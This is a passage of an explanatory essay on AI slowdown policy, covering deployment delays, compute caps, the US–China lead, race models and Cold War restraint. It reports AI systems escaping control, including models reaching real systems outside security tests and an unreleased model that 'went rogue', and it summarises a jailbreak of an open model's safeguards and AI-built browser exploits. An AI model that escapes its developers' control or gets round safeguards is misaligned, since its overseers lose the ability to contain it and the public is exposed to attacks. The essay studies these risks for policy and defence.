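These estimates depend on the model's assumptions, including that computing power grows at a fixed rate whatever happens to AI progress, and that AI quickly improves its *research taste*, the ability to tell which experiments are worth doing. Bodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, built a variant in which AI is much slower to learn one part of research taste, namely judging whether a good test result will lead to something useful in the real world. This change delays the arrival of AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by 20 months, from June 2027 to February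 2029. That is four times the delay from even a 90-day waiting period. Bodkin's result shows how uncertain the underlying timetable is, though it doesn't show that the estimated delays are wrong.

The details of the rule also matter. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, Wang (2026) suggests that developers send an auditor a digital fingerprint of each new model version. They could then use that version only for safety testing for a fixed number of days, though they could keep training it. Wang considered also blocking training of the next version, which would cause more delay. She decided against it because developers would have a reason to submit fewer versions, and could accumulate better algorithms during the wait and then advance suddenly.

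Limits on computing power could slow progress much more. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies use at most 15 percent of their computing power for capability research and the rest for customers, safety research and other purposes. They estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay the *intelligence explosion*, a period of extremely fast AI self-improvement, by roughly a year. Lifland and Dean (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, would ideally combine a cap with a waiting period, because the cap slows progress immediately and the waiting period has more effect in the long run.

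All these figures assume that the leading developers adopt the measure. When one company acts alone, its American competitors are the followers, and they may be only weeks behind it or level with it. If OpenAI reaches a capability on schedule, Anthropic's six-week wait does not delay the capability's first arrival. This is why the second step of Amodei's plan matters more than the first for gaining time. Häggström notes that Amodei is not willing to adopt the longer waiting period without guarantees that competitors will do the same.

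### Does any slowdown hand China the lead?

Leavy (2026) argues in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* that there are two ways to win the AI race, and that Amodei's plan threatens both. One is to make the open-weight model that everyone else builds on. The other is to reach superintelligence first.

The second claim is easy to test. If every American developer adopted a 14-day waiting period and it delayed superintelligence by 37 days, a seven-month lead would shrink to 5.8 months with no spillover, or to 6.4 months if half the delay also slowed China. China would not take the lead in either case. A 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, leaving a lead of 2.9 months with no spillover or 4.9 months with half. If China is really only four months behind and nothing spills over, the 60-day wait would eliminate the lead. Leavy's objection is therefore wrong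 about the steps Anthropic has taken but could be right about the ones it wants from Congress.

His point about open-weight models is more about influence than safety. He notes that people downloaded Qwen, a family of Chinese open models, three billion times in six months, and he worries that developing countries are coming to depend on Chinese technology. But China took the lead in open models before any slowdown. The plan could hurt American open models in future by requiring testing and control before release, rather than by slowing frontier development.

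Losing the lead might also do less damage than Leavy and Amodei fear. Bauschard argues that better drones require factories, minerals, engineers and trained soldiers as well as a better model. Parrack points out that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. Even if the two countries' models were equally good, the United States could run about nine times as many copies. It might also regain its lead. If American research really is 1.9 times as fast at equal capability, American labs would need about eight months to get seven months ahead again. That depends on keeping their methods secret and on export controls continuing to work.

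### How much time safety needs

The AI Futures Project criticizes Amodei for asking for too little slowdown. Lifland reads Amodei's second essay as implying that a domestic slowdown alone can make the risk very small, although Amodei never says so explicitly and also wants talks with China. Lifland thinks making the risk that small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, because developers are more than a year or two from knowing how to make superintelligent AI safe. He therefore wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If that fails and China is determined to race, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they can without losing.

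The formula mostly supports him on what one country can achieve. Suppose the leader is *T* months from a capability and stops for good. The follower, *L* months behind, continues at a fraction 1 − *s* of its old speed and arrives after (*T* + *L*)/(1 − *s*) months. If *T* is 12, *L* is 7 and *s* is 0.5, the follower arrives in 38 months. A permanent American halt would thus delay first arrival by 26 months, compared with 7 if there were no spillover. The delay would reach the "many years" that Lifland thinks necessary only if *s* were high. At 0.75, it would be 64 months.

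Häggström thinks Anthropic should stop anyway, because a company that may be about to destroy the world should delay doing so whatever its competitors do. He compares Amodei's plan to slowing from 90 kilometers an hour to 85 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. The formula doesn't settle that moral question, but if one company stops, the world gains little time unless its American competitors and China slow down too, either because they follow its example or because they depended on its work.

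Amodei and Lifland disagree mainly about how much a year of work can improve safety, and neither has good evidence for his answer. A year might be plenty if better engineering can solve today's problems, but it might make almost no difference if safe superintelligence requires discoveries that nobody knows how to make.

Some of the benefit may not require a delay. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a lab that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. The lab can expand safety research by taking computing power from either of the other two uses, but only cuts to capability research slow the frontier. In the baseline case, taking computing power from customers, mostly early on, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the danger is smaller to begin with. The best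 rule Gan tested that also cuts capability research lowers the chance by at most one more percentage point.

These percentages depend on how productive Gan assumes safety research to be, and he limits how long the lab may delay any capability, so the result is weak evidence about a slowdown lasting several years. It does suggest that a government acting alone could instead require its developers to serve fewer customers and do more safety research. Then *d* would be zero and its lead over China would stay the same, but the companies would lose revenue, which could eventually slow them down.

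## Judge whether safe AI in some states can protect the rest

A state cannot make foreign developers careful by restraining its own, but it may be able to limit the damage they cause. If an American company fixes a flaw in a web browser, the fix protects users in every country, even against attackers who use a Chinese model.

Such protection could be very valuable. In the earlier example of five states that each run a 10 percent risk, one state's tenfold improvement in safety lowered the total risk from 41 to 35 percent. A defence that stopped half of all catastrophes, whichever state they began in, would lower it to 23 percent. One that stopped only 17 percent of them would roughly match the tenfold improvement. These numbers are invented, and for some dangers nobody has a defence that good.

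### How careful developers might defend everyone else

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and later joined Anthropic, is the best-known advocate of this idea. He hopes that careful developers will together be powerful enough to contain careless ones, either by keeping them from deploying dangerous AI or by keeping that AI from causing a catastrophe. His *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* discusses four main kinds of intervention, including successful but careful AI projects. Safe AI could repair software, help with safety research and watch for dangerous projects. A rogue AI would then find fewer security holes, and would have to compete for money and allies with systems as capable as itself.

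Karnofsky sees a danger in moving too slowly as well as too fast. If careful developers stop building advanced AI, careless ones end up with the strongest systems and nobody can contain them. A leader that relies on defence therefore has less room for a long slowdown than one that only wants to delay a capability. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Karnofsky, summarises him as giving roughly even odds that things go well if people remain reckless.

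UK AISI applies similar reasoning to cyberattacks, where defenders with access to the best closed models have time to prepare before open-weight models catch up. They have to use that time because nobody can withdraw weights once they are published.

In the ideal case, the leader discovers a dangerous capability first and gives it only to people it trusts. They repair software, develop vaccines and treatments, and learn to detect attacks before an unrestricted version appears, so attackers find fewer easy targets when it does.

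Safe AI in some states can protect the rest only if defence takes fewer resources or less time than attack, defenders can finish before the follower catches up, and the protection reaches other countries. With the lag somewhere between four and ten months, the four main dangers compare roughly as follows.

| Danger | Is defence cheaper or faster? | Can defenders be ready within the lag? | Does protection reach other countries? |
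|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Not yet, but it may become so | Only the best-run organizations | Yes, through shared software, if people install updates |
| Biological weapons | Usually not | Only in part | Designs do, but supplies arrive late |
| AI that escapes control | Only if defenders have better AI that they can trust | Unknown | Only with other governments' help |
| Hostile use by a state | Rarely, and nuclear deterrence matters more | Only in part, since a state keeps looking for weaknesses | Mainly to allies |

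### What restricted release achieved in 2026

Cyberattacks are the only one of these dangers for which anyone has tried a preparation window and can look at the results, though Karnofsky himself listed them as an overrated AI risk in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*.

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders, including Mozilla, through a program called Project Glasswing. Version 150 of Mozilla's Firefox browser fixed 271 vulnerabilities that the model had found, while an earlier search with Claude Opus 4.6 had led to 22 fixes, according to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reported that Mozilla made 423 security fixes in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined. Firefox's technology chief, Bobby Holley, wrote that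 "Defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

Most software makers could not keep up. By May 22, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities, and Anthropic acknowledged in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that verifying and repairing flaws had become the bottleneck. According to Anthropic figures relayed by the security project Openwall (2026), the company had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities to 281 open-source projects and knew of 97 repairs, or 6 percent. At that pace, the rest would have taken almost two years. The pace probably rose as maintainers worked through the reports, but some asked Anthropic to send fewer because they needed time to design patches.

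The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, found it strange that so few flaws had been fixed and criticized Anthropic for withholding details. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. If he is right, attackers could have searched for the same flaws with other models, and restricting Mythos gave defenders less of a head start than Anthropic claimed. But attackers must still turn a flaw into a working attack. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks that mostly measure this ability and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend.

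The head start lasted a little under five months. In mid-August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, an open-weight model trained to find vulnerabilities. The company held back the weights for two weeks while it let selected security partners use the model, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The published model had weak safeguards. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past them in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests, using simple techniques that failed against Claude. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but researchers at Epoch AI met no refusals when they used GLM-5.3 to simulate attacks.

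GLM-5.3 may not have fully matched Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues treat the two as similar because both can build complete attacks on their own. But on Epoch's cyber index, GLM-5.3 only matched the closed models of early 2026, which came out before Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the old trend, so if open models keep following that trend six or seven months behind, they will take 13 or 14 months from April 2026 to reach its level. They could get there much sooner if they make a similar jump. So the window for moderately difficult attacks was about five months, and the window for the hardest ones may still be open.

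Restricting a model also keeps it from many defenders. According to Baptista and Chen's Reuters report, Z.ai argued that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced tools too. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes a partial solution, in which customers who verify their identity can use the company's models for security work that it would otherwise block. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic can keep such limits in place indefinitely, whereas Z.ai's were temporary. A developer that intends to publish its weights can only delay the end of the window.

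### The Firefox study

A software fix protects people only after they install it. Mozilla publishes changes to Firefox's code before it sends them to users. During this interval, called the *patch gap*, attackers can learn about flaws that users still have.

Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested whether an unsophisticated attacker could take advantage of this gap with an open-weight model. They gave GLM-5.3 up to 48 hours per attempt and only the information that was public when each version of Firefox came out. The model produced working attacks on all six versions released between September 17 and October 26, the fastest in 12 hours. Visiting a web page was enough to let the attacker read files on the user's computer.

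Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing power. The whole Firefox project cost over $100,000, including early experiments and a realistic test environment, so a real attacker starting from nothing might need more than $1,000. Similar attempts against Google's Chrome failed after about $100,000 of spending, but the researchers do not consider this strong evidence that Chrome would withstand better prompts or stronger models. The attacks on the most recent Firefox versions depended on a flaw that Mozilla did not know about. The researchers reported it, and Mozilla fixed it on October 27, which should make further attacks harder.

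There were earlier signs of this problem in restricted models. In tests by Anthropic, Mythos Preview turned 8 of 18 recent Firefox fixes and 8 of 21 Windows fixes into working attacks. Mozilla and Google now update their browsers every week, but even that may be too slow. If a fix becomes public at a random moment in a weekly cycle, users wait more than two days for it five times out of seven, and GLM-5.3 needed less than two days to build an attack.

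Software makers can do more without finding new flaws. Ament and colleagues suggest that they keep fixes private until they can ship them, and move fixes from test versions to final versions faster. Their study showed what an attacker could do but did not show that anyone had done it. They make no claim about whether open models favor attackers or defenders overall.

### The rise in attacks in autumn 2026

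For months, officials saw many more vulnerabilities being fixed than usual but no matching increase in attacks. This was still true in early November, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). The Linux project had just fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month.

On November 24, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. Attackers were combining automated hacking tools with cheap open models, or with access to other models bought from illegal resellers. One of these tools was reportedly used in an October attack that compromised the European Commission. None of the weaknesses involved were new, according to Martin (2026) in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. Good security practice would have prevented nearly everything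 the agency saw, and the tools are easy to detect, at least for now.

The restricted models had mainly helped find unknown flaws in software such as Firefox. Finding those flaws does not protect a company that has left an old password exposed. Ordinary organizations could have used the preparation window to fix such basic weaknesses, but many evidently did not.

The early repairs may have prevented some attacks despite the rise. If they halved the chance that an attack succeeds while cheap AI tripled the number of attempts, successful attacks would rise by half, but without the repairs they would have tripled. Nobody has measured either number. The rise also began soon after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, but this could be a coincidence, since the NCSC blamed cheap open models in general and resellers as well. Developers of closed models can at least try to shut out the resellers, which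 is one way the leader's own precautions could reduce attacks in other countries.

Dave Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders for now, as reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). He argues that an attacker's AI gets a clear signal when an attack works and can try again when it fails. Defenders lack a clear measure of success, and a bad patch to a live system can cause the disruption they were trying to prevent, so a person has to approve each step. Chismon considers automated defence too immature to rely on and advises organizations to keep improving their security in traditional ways.

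The balance could later shift towards defenders, because a repaired flaw usually stays fixed and one repair protects everyone who installs it, while attackers have to keep finding new flaws. But that advantage will take time to build up, and attackers' tools are improving quickly. On December 1 the UK's AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that both models had solved its hardest simulated network in every completed run, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. The network had stronger security than earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. The testers had turned off the models' safeguards.

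These results start another preparation window. If open models stay six or seven months behind, anyone might be able to download this ability by the middle of 2027. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reported that the NCSC has told organizations to connect fewer systems to the internet and to install patches within hours. Organizations that took months to act in 2026 would have to change a great deal to meet that standard.

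### Biological weapons

Defence against biological weapons is much harder. A contagious virus spreads on its own, but defenders have to detect it, develop a vaccine or treatment, manufacture it and deliver it. Scientists published the genome of the virus that causes Covid-19 in January 2020, and regulators authorized the first vaccines that December. That was unusually fast for a vaccine, but it still took longer than the lag between the United States and China in AI is likely to last, and many poorer countries waited much longer for doses.

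Defenders also cannot prepare for a biological virus the way Mozilla prepared for attacks on Firefox. Mozilla could search its own code and fix the flaws it found. Defenders cannot vaccinate people in advance against every virus somebody might design, or vaccinate them as often as software is updated.

Some measures work against many pathogens. Governments can stockpile protective masks, improve ventilation in buildings and test sewage for signs of an outbreak. Companies that sell custom DNA can refuse orders for dangerous sequences. Better AI could help design all of these measures, but most require construction, manufacturing or new laws, so a window of several months would be long enough to start them but rarely to finish them.

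Defenses also differ in how much they protect other countries. Early warning of an outbreak helps every country that hears of it, and other countries can get a published vaccine design within seconds. But a DNA company that checks its orders protects the world only if terrorists can't buy from another company that doesn't.

The leader's restrictions therefore matter more here than in cybersecurity, because there is less to fall back on once they fail. Extending the window even briefly would help, but the leader doesn't know how long it is because the published estimates of the lag leave out biology. CAISI did find that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did. A state that plans to rely on defences should begin building them before its own developers reach the dangerous capability.

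### AI systems that escape control abroad

An AI system that escaped from a foreign developer would probably exploit many of the same weaknesses that criminal hackers do, at least at first. During security tests in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real computer systems outside the tests, mostly using basic methods. Fixing the weaknesses that hackers exploit would also help contain an AI.

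The defenders might also have better AI. If the escaped system came from a developer seven months behind, and the leader had kept advancing, the leader's AI could complete tasks almost four times as long as those the escaped system could. It might find the escaped system's copies, or secure computers before the copies reached them. This is the strongest version of Karnofsky's argument because it does not require the careless developer to cooperate.

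But the advantage is only useful if the leader can trust its own AI. An American system assigned to contain a rogue Chinese one might have the same flaws. A leader that uses its lead for safety research improves its chances, and the invented figure of 17 percent at the start could then be achievable. If nobody knows how to control such systems, giving one of them authority over the world's computers would increase the danger.

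Stopping an escaped AI also requires access to the computers it is running on. The United States can order an American data center to shut down its computers, but it cannot order one in China or Brazil to do so. If the AI has copied itself to several countries, a slow response by one government may leave enough copies for it to recover. Governments would have to arrange emergency contacts and procedures in advance, even if they agree on nothing else about AI.

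The follower's AI can also help protect people from the leader's. The AI company Hugging Face used an open Chinese model, an earlier version of GLM, to secure its systems after an unreleased model from the American company OpenAI went rogue.

### Hostile states and frightened rivals

A hostile government is harder to defend against than a criminal. It can spend far more than $1,000 on an attack, steal a model while access is still restricted, and keep looking until it finds a weakness. Repairing software still makes its attacks harder and more expensive, and helps allies who use the same software. But repairs do not stop an army from using AI to plan operations or guide its drones.

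Nuclear weapons limit what a country can achieve with better AI. In the interview *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*, the two researchers argue that a state can resist a stronger one as long as it can retaliate after a first strike. The United States is 15 times richer than Russia and still cannot force it to obey. AI might help to find submarines and mobile missiles, but the ocean is vast and noisy, and the other side can take countermeasures. The United States therefore probably could not protect other countries by using a lead in AI to disarm a rival. Its nuclear weapons would also protect it if it fell behind.

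Rivals might act before a country's lead grew large enough to overcome these limits. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that great powers would fear for their survival if a rival alone were about to build superintelligence. Delaney explains in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that they expect the other powers to launch cyberattacks on the rival's data centers, or even strike its computing and energy facilities by force. A careful state that wanted to protect everyone could face the same attacks, because it would look much like one that wanted to rule them.

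*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that this threat could usefully discourage any state from seeking an overwhelming lead, if governments also take steps to keep the threat from starting a war. That would prevent domination, but it would also stop a benevolent leading state from becoming strong enough to contain every careless developer. Acting on Karnofsky's hope that careful developers might stop careless ones is therefore most dangerous when a nuclear-armed government backs the careless developer.

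The leader can still choose defences that threaten nobody. A browser update protects Chinese users as well as American ones, and a vaccine does not make a first strike easier. A secret list of software flaws can threaten a rival, because it can guide attacks as well as repairs until the software makers have fixed everything on it. The rival cannot tell which use the leader intends, though it can observe how quickly the repairs arrive.

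## Predict how rivals respond to restraint

The earlier calculations of a slowdown's benefit used a fixed number for the follower's reaction, but real rivals choose whether to match a leader's restraint, ignore it or exploit it. Researchers have modeled this choice mathematically, and in several Cold War cases one superpower held back first and waited to see what the other would do.

### A race in which caution costs speed

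*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum *μ*. It then chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds its AI first, and that AI causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − *s*.

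A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the hostility between the teams. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the second team must cut its own safety to just under *s* − Δ. Overtaking is then worth about *s* − Δ to it, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The second team gives up if letting the leader win is worth at least as much, so the highest safety level at which the leader still wins is

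s = Δ / e

or complete safety if Δ is larger than *e*. With a lead of 0.3 and hostility of 0.5, the leader can afford to be 60 percent safe. If hostility rises to 1, it can afford only 30 percent, because the second team will now take much larger risks to win. Extra teams make the race more dangerous because they shrink the lead. The average gap between the best two of *n* teams is *μ*/(*n* + 1), which is half as large with five teams as with two.

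Now suppose no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it. But it would have won anyway in one case out of *n*, and in those cases the cut makes its own AI more dangerous, for an expected loss of ε/*n*. The gain and the loss are equal when *s* = *μ*/(*en*). With two teams, each expects to win half the time, so each has a lot to lose from carelessness.

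Teams lose some of that caution when they learn how capable they or their rivals are. A team that learns it is weak has little to lose by taking risks, and a team that learns a rival is close behind has to cut corners to stay ahead. The table gives the risk of disaster when *μ* is 1.5. At that value, dropping every precaution makes up two thirds of the gap between the weakest possible team and the strongest.

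| Race | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, hostility 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Two teams, hostility 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| Five teams, hostility 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |

These figures depend heavily on *μ*. If it is 3 instead of 1.5, talent matters more than recklessness, and the 52 percent falls to 30 percent. The model also assumes that the highest score always wins, that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, and that every precaution slows a team down. But some real precautions, such as guarding model weights, help a leader stay ahead.

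### Luck, secrecy and desperate followers

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, dropped the assumption that the better competitor always wins. In their model of two states, the first state's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + exp(−m(k₁ − k₂)))

where *k* is a state's capability minus its safety, and *m* is the *decisiveness* of the race. A state that is 0.2 ahead wins 55 percent of the time if *m* is 1 and 88 percent of the time if *m* is 10. A more decisive race is usually more dangerous because states gain more from each corner they cut.

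Luck also changes the conclusion about whether it is dangerous for states to know each other's capabilities. States with this knowledge may relax if they are far apart, or race harder if they are close. In one worked case, open knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only if *m* is above about 6. In less decisive races, open knowledge makes states safer.

Emery-Xu and colleagues give a historical example of the harm that secrecy can do. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force expected the Soviets to have hundreds of intercontinental missiles by 1959, so the United States was racing against missiles that did not exist. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had 4 such missiles, compared with its own 40, and by 1965 it had built more than 1,000. Albert Einstein said after the Second World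 War that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. A leader that slows down in secret may create the same problem, because its rival will keep racing without knowing that the leader has slowed.

The danger grows further if the loser's technology can also cause a disaster. Neither state can then make the world safe alone, so each invests less in safety. This version fits loss of control better than the original model, since the loser's AI can escape too.

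In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model states that can use a new technology early or wait until they understand it better. A follower that is only moderately hostile, or far behind, waits at least until it has caught up. A very hostile follower that is fairly close takes the greatest risks, using technology it barely understands because it expects to lose otherwise. If it catches up, it becomes more careful and the shared danger falls.

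This result and the earlier one, that a small lead is dangerous, could both hold in an American slowdown, even though they seem to conflict. The United States would have less room for caution, and China would have less reason to gamble. Tighter chip controls could have the opposite effects, unless they left China so far behind that it gave up the race. Which effect is larger in practice can't be determined from the models, because it depends on whose systems are more dangerous to begin with.

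### How safer technology can increase the danger

A driver with better brakes may drive faster. Stafford and colleagues find a similar effect, called *risk compensation*, in technology races. Making a dangerous technology somewhat safer can tempt states to use it when they would otherwise have waited or chosen something weaker.

Suppose a follower considers losing the race 60 percent as bad as a shared disaster. It has a cautious system with a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster, and a powerful one with a 40 percent chance. If there is no disaster, the follower wins 25 percent of the time with the cautious system and 70 percent with the powerful one. Counting a disaster as a loss of 1, its expected losses are:

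cautious: 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.48

powerful: 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.30 × 0.6 = 0.51

The follower therefore uses the cautious system, and the world faces a 5 percent risk. Then safety researchers cut the powerful system's risk from 40 to 30 percent. Its expected loss falls to 0.43, the follower switches to it, and the world's risk rises from 5 to 30 percent. The researchers would have to get the powerful system's risk below 5 percent to leave the world safer than it was at the start.

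The outcome depends on how hostile the follower is. If it considers losing to be 80 percent as bad as a disaster, its expected loss before the improvement is 0.54 with the powerful system and 0.62 without it, so it uses the powerful system from the start. The same research then lowers the world's risk from 40 to 30 percent. The example also assumes that the follower knows the risks and cares about them. A developer that ignores danger is probably using its most powerful system already, so safety research can't make it more reckless.

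Risk compensation is therefore mainly a concern for systems that developers are holding back, because a partial fix could persuade a developer to release one too early. The concern is a much weaker objection to improving the safety of models that millions of people already use.

### When restraint pays without an agreement

Most of these models leave out states' ability to watch each other and change course. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can adjust their speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed fraction *g* of a company's top speed. Once the more advanced company gets ahead of that knowledge, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

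Two companies that are level do better by keeping pace with safety together than by racing together if

λ ≥ (1 − g) × G

where λ is the effective yearly rate of disaster from racing, and *G* is the rate at which both companies' profits grow if both race. If *G* is 40 percent a year and safety advances at half of top speed, pacing together is better once the disaster rate reaches 20 percent a year. That is a very high threshold, but companies in the model count only their own lost profits. A government that also counts its citizens' lives should want to slow down at a much lower risk.

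When the risk is low enough, both companies race, and when it is high enough, they pace themselves without any agreement. In between, either outcome is possible, depending on what each expects the other to do. A company may even gain by pausing alone, because its rival also has reason to avoid a disaster. But in the pacing strategy that Fudenberg and Koh describe, a company that is behind keeps racing until it draws level. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to the United States and China. If they do, a country that pauses while ahead should expect its rival to catch up before showing any restraint.

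Secrecy makes pacing harder to maintain. If a company can hide its progress until it releases a product, it can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, so it has more reason to cheat. In the earlier models, more information could increase the danger, but that was information about who was ahead, not about whether a competitor was still holding back. The safest arrangement might show whether competitors are holding back while revealing as little as possible about who is ahead, which would be difficult in practice.

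*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can either pause or race towards superintelligence, where racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. The model has four possible situations, depending mainly on how bad each state considers a catastrophe compared with the benefit of winning. The last column of the table applies this result to a leader that pauses first.

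| Situation | What the two states prefer | Likely effect if the leader pauses first |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Both prefer to pause | The follower pauses, and would probably have done so anyway |
| Trust | Each would pause if it could rely on the other | A mutual pause may begin |
| Subversion | The leader prefers to pause, the follower to race | The follower uses the time to catch up |
| Preemption | Both prefer to race | The follower races on, and the leader wants to resume |

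A pause is most useful as a signal in the Trust situation, where only distrust keeps both states from pausing. A follower that wants to race will do so even if it is certain the leader has stopped. Roussel and colleagues find that Preemption is most likely when the two states are nearly level. A leader that pauses in a Trust situation and waits too long for the follower to respond could therefore lose its lead and end up in a Preemption situation.

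### Osgood's proposal

In his 1962 book *An Alternative to War or Surrender*, the American psychologist Charles Osgood suggested a way to build trust with a suspicious rival. He called it GRIT, short for graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction. A state announces a small concession, explains that it is part of a deliberate policy of reducing tension, and carries it out on schedule. It invites the rival to respond in kind but goes ahead without requiring a promise.

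The rival must be able to check that the state has done what it announced. If the rival responds in kind, the next concession can be larger. If the rival takes advantage, the state pushes back just enough to restore its position and then tries again. It keeps its nuclear deterrent throughout, so no single mistake leaves it defenceless. Osgood thought each superpower would dismiss one friendly act by the other as a trick, but would find a long series of kept promises much harder to dismiss.

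President John F. Kennedy did something similar in June 1963, when he announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. Within two months, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The treaty had other causes too. The governments had been negotiating for years, the public was worried about radioactive fallout, and the Cuban missile crisis had recently frightened both sides.

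### Three later Cold War cases

In November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. The United States ended its offensive program and had destroyed its stocks by 1973. Both countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, but the Soviet government then secretly expanded its program. Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise, did much of the work.

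The convention did not provide for inspections, and Soviet scientists worked in closed cities that, as Emery-Xu and colleagues note, most maps did not show. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments were suspicious, but they learned the scale of the program only after Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its senior scientists, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the program had existed.

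The distrust was mutual. Ken Alibek, once Biopreparat's second-in-command, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon and assumed the Americans had only hidden their program better. The American renunciation was genuine, but it did not convince them. Still, the United States gave up little, because Nixon's advisers doubted that the weapons were militarily useful and the country kept its nuclear deterrent. The renunciation also made a worldwide ban easier to negotiate.

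The roles reversed in August 1985, when the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev stopped nuclear testing and invited the United States to join him. He extended the moratorium several times, and the Soviet Union did not test again until February 1987. The United States carried out more than 20 tests in those nearly 19 months. The Reagan administration said it needed them to keep its weapons reliable and develop new ones. It also doubted that anyone could verify a ban, and pointed out that the Soviets had tested heavily just before they stopped.

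The Reagan administration could see that Soviet testing had stopped, but it kept testing mainly because it wanted to. Seismometers can detect all but the smallest underground explosions, and in 1986 the Soviets let American scientists from a private group install instruments near their main test site. Gorbachev's restraint may have helped later. The two governments began new talks on testing in 1987, and in 1988 each let the other's experts measure an explosion at its test site. But the United States did not stop testing until 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed and Congress had voted for a moratorium.

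Restraint finally brought a quick response in 1991. In September, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons, remove short-range nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines, and take its bombers off alert. He asked Gorbachev to respond, and eight days later Gorbachev announced very similar steps. By contrast, the two countries had just spent nine years negotiating START, a treaty to reduce their long-range nuclear weapons.

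The 1991 promises covered thousands of warheads but did not provide for inspections. Foreign governments could see Soviet weapons leaving Eastern Europe and the Soviet republics outside Russia, but they could not count the warheads that Russia later destroyed, and American officials came to doubt that Russia had kept all its promises. Both sides had strong reasons of their own to act. An attempted coup in Moscow that August had raised fears that the Soviet government would lose control of its warheads, and the end of the Warsaw Pact had left many short-range weapons on both sides without a purpose.

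### Why rivals matched some steps and not others

| What the first mover gave up | Cost to the first mover | Could the rival check? | Did the rival want the same limit? | Did the rival match it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atmospheric nuclear tests, 1963 | Low, since it could test underground | Yes | Yes | Yes, within two months |
| Biological weapons, 1969 | Low | Only in part | No | On paper, but not in practice |
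| All nuclear tests, 1985–87 | Moderate | Mostly | No | No |
| Short-range nuclear weapons, 1991 | Low | Only in part | Yes | Yes, in eight days |

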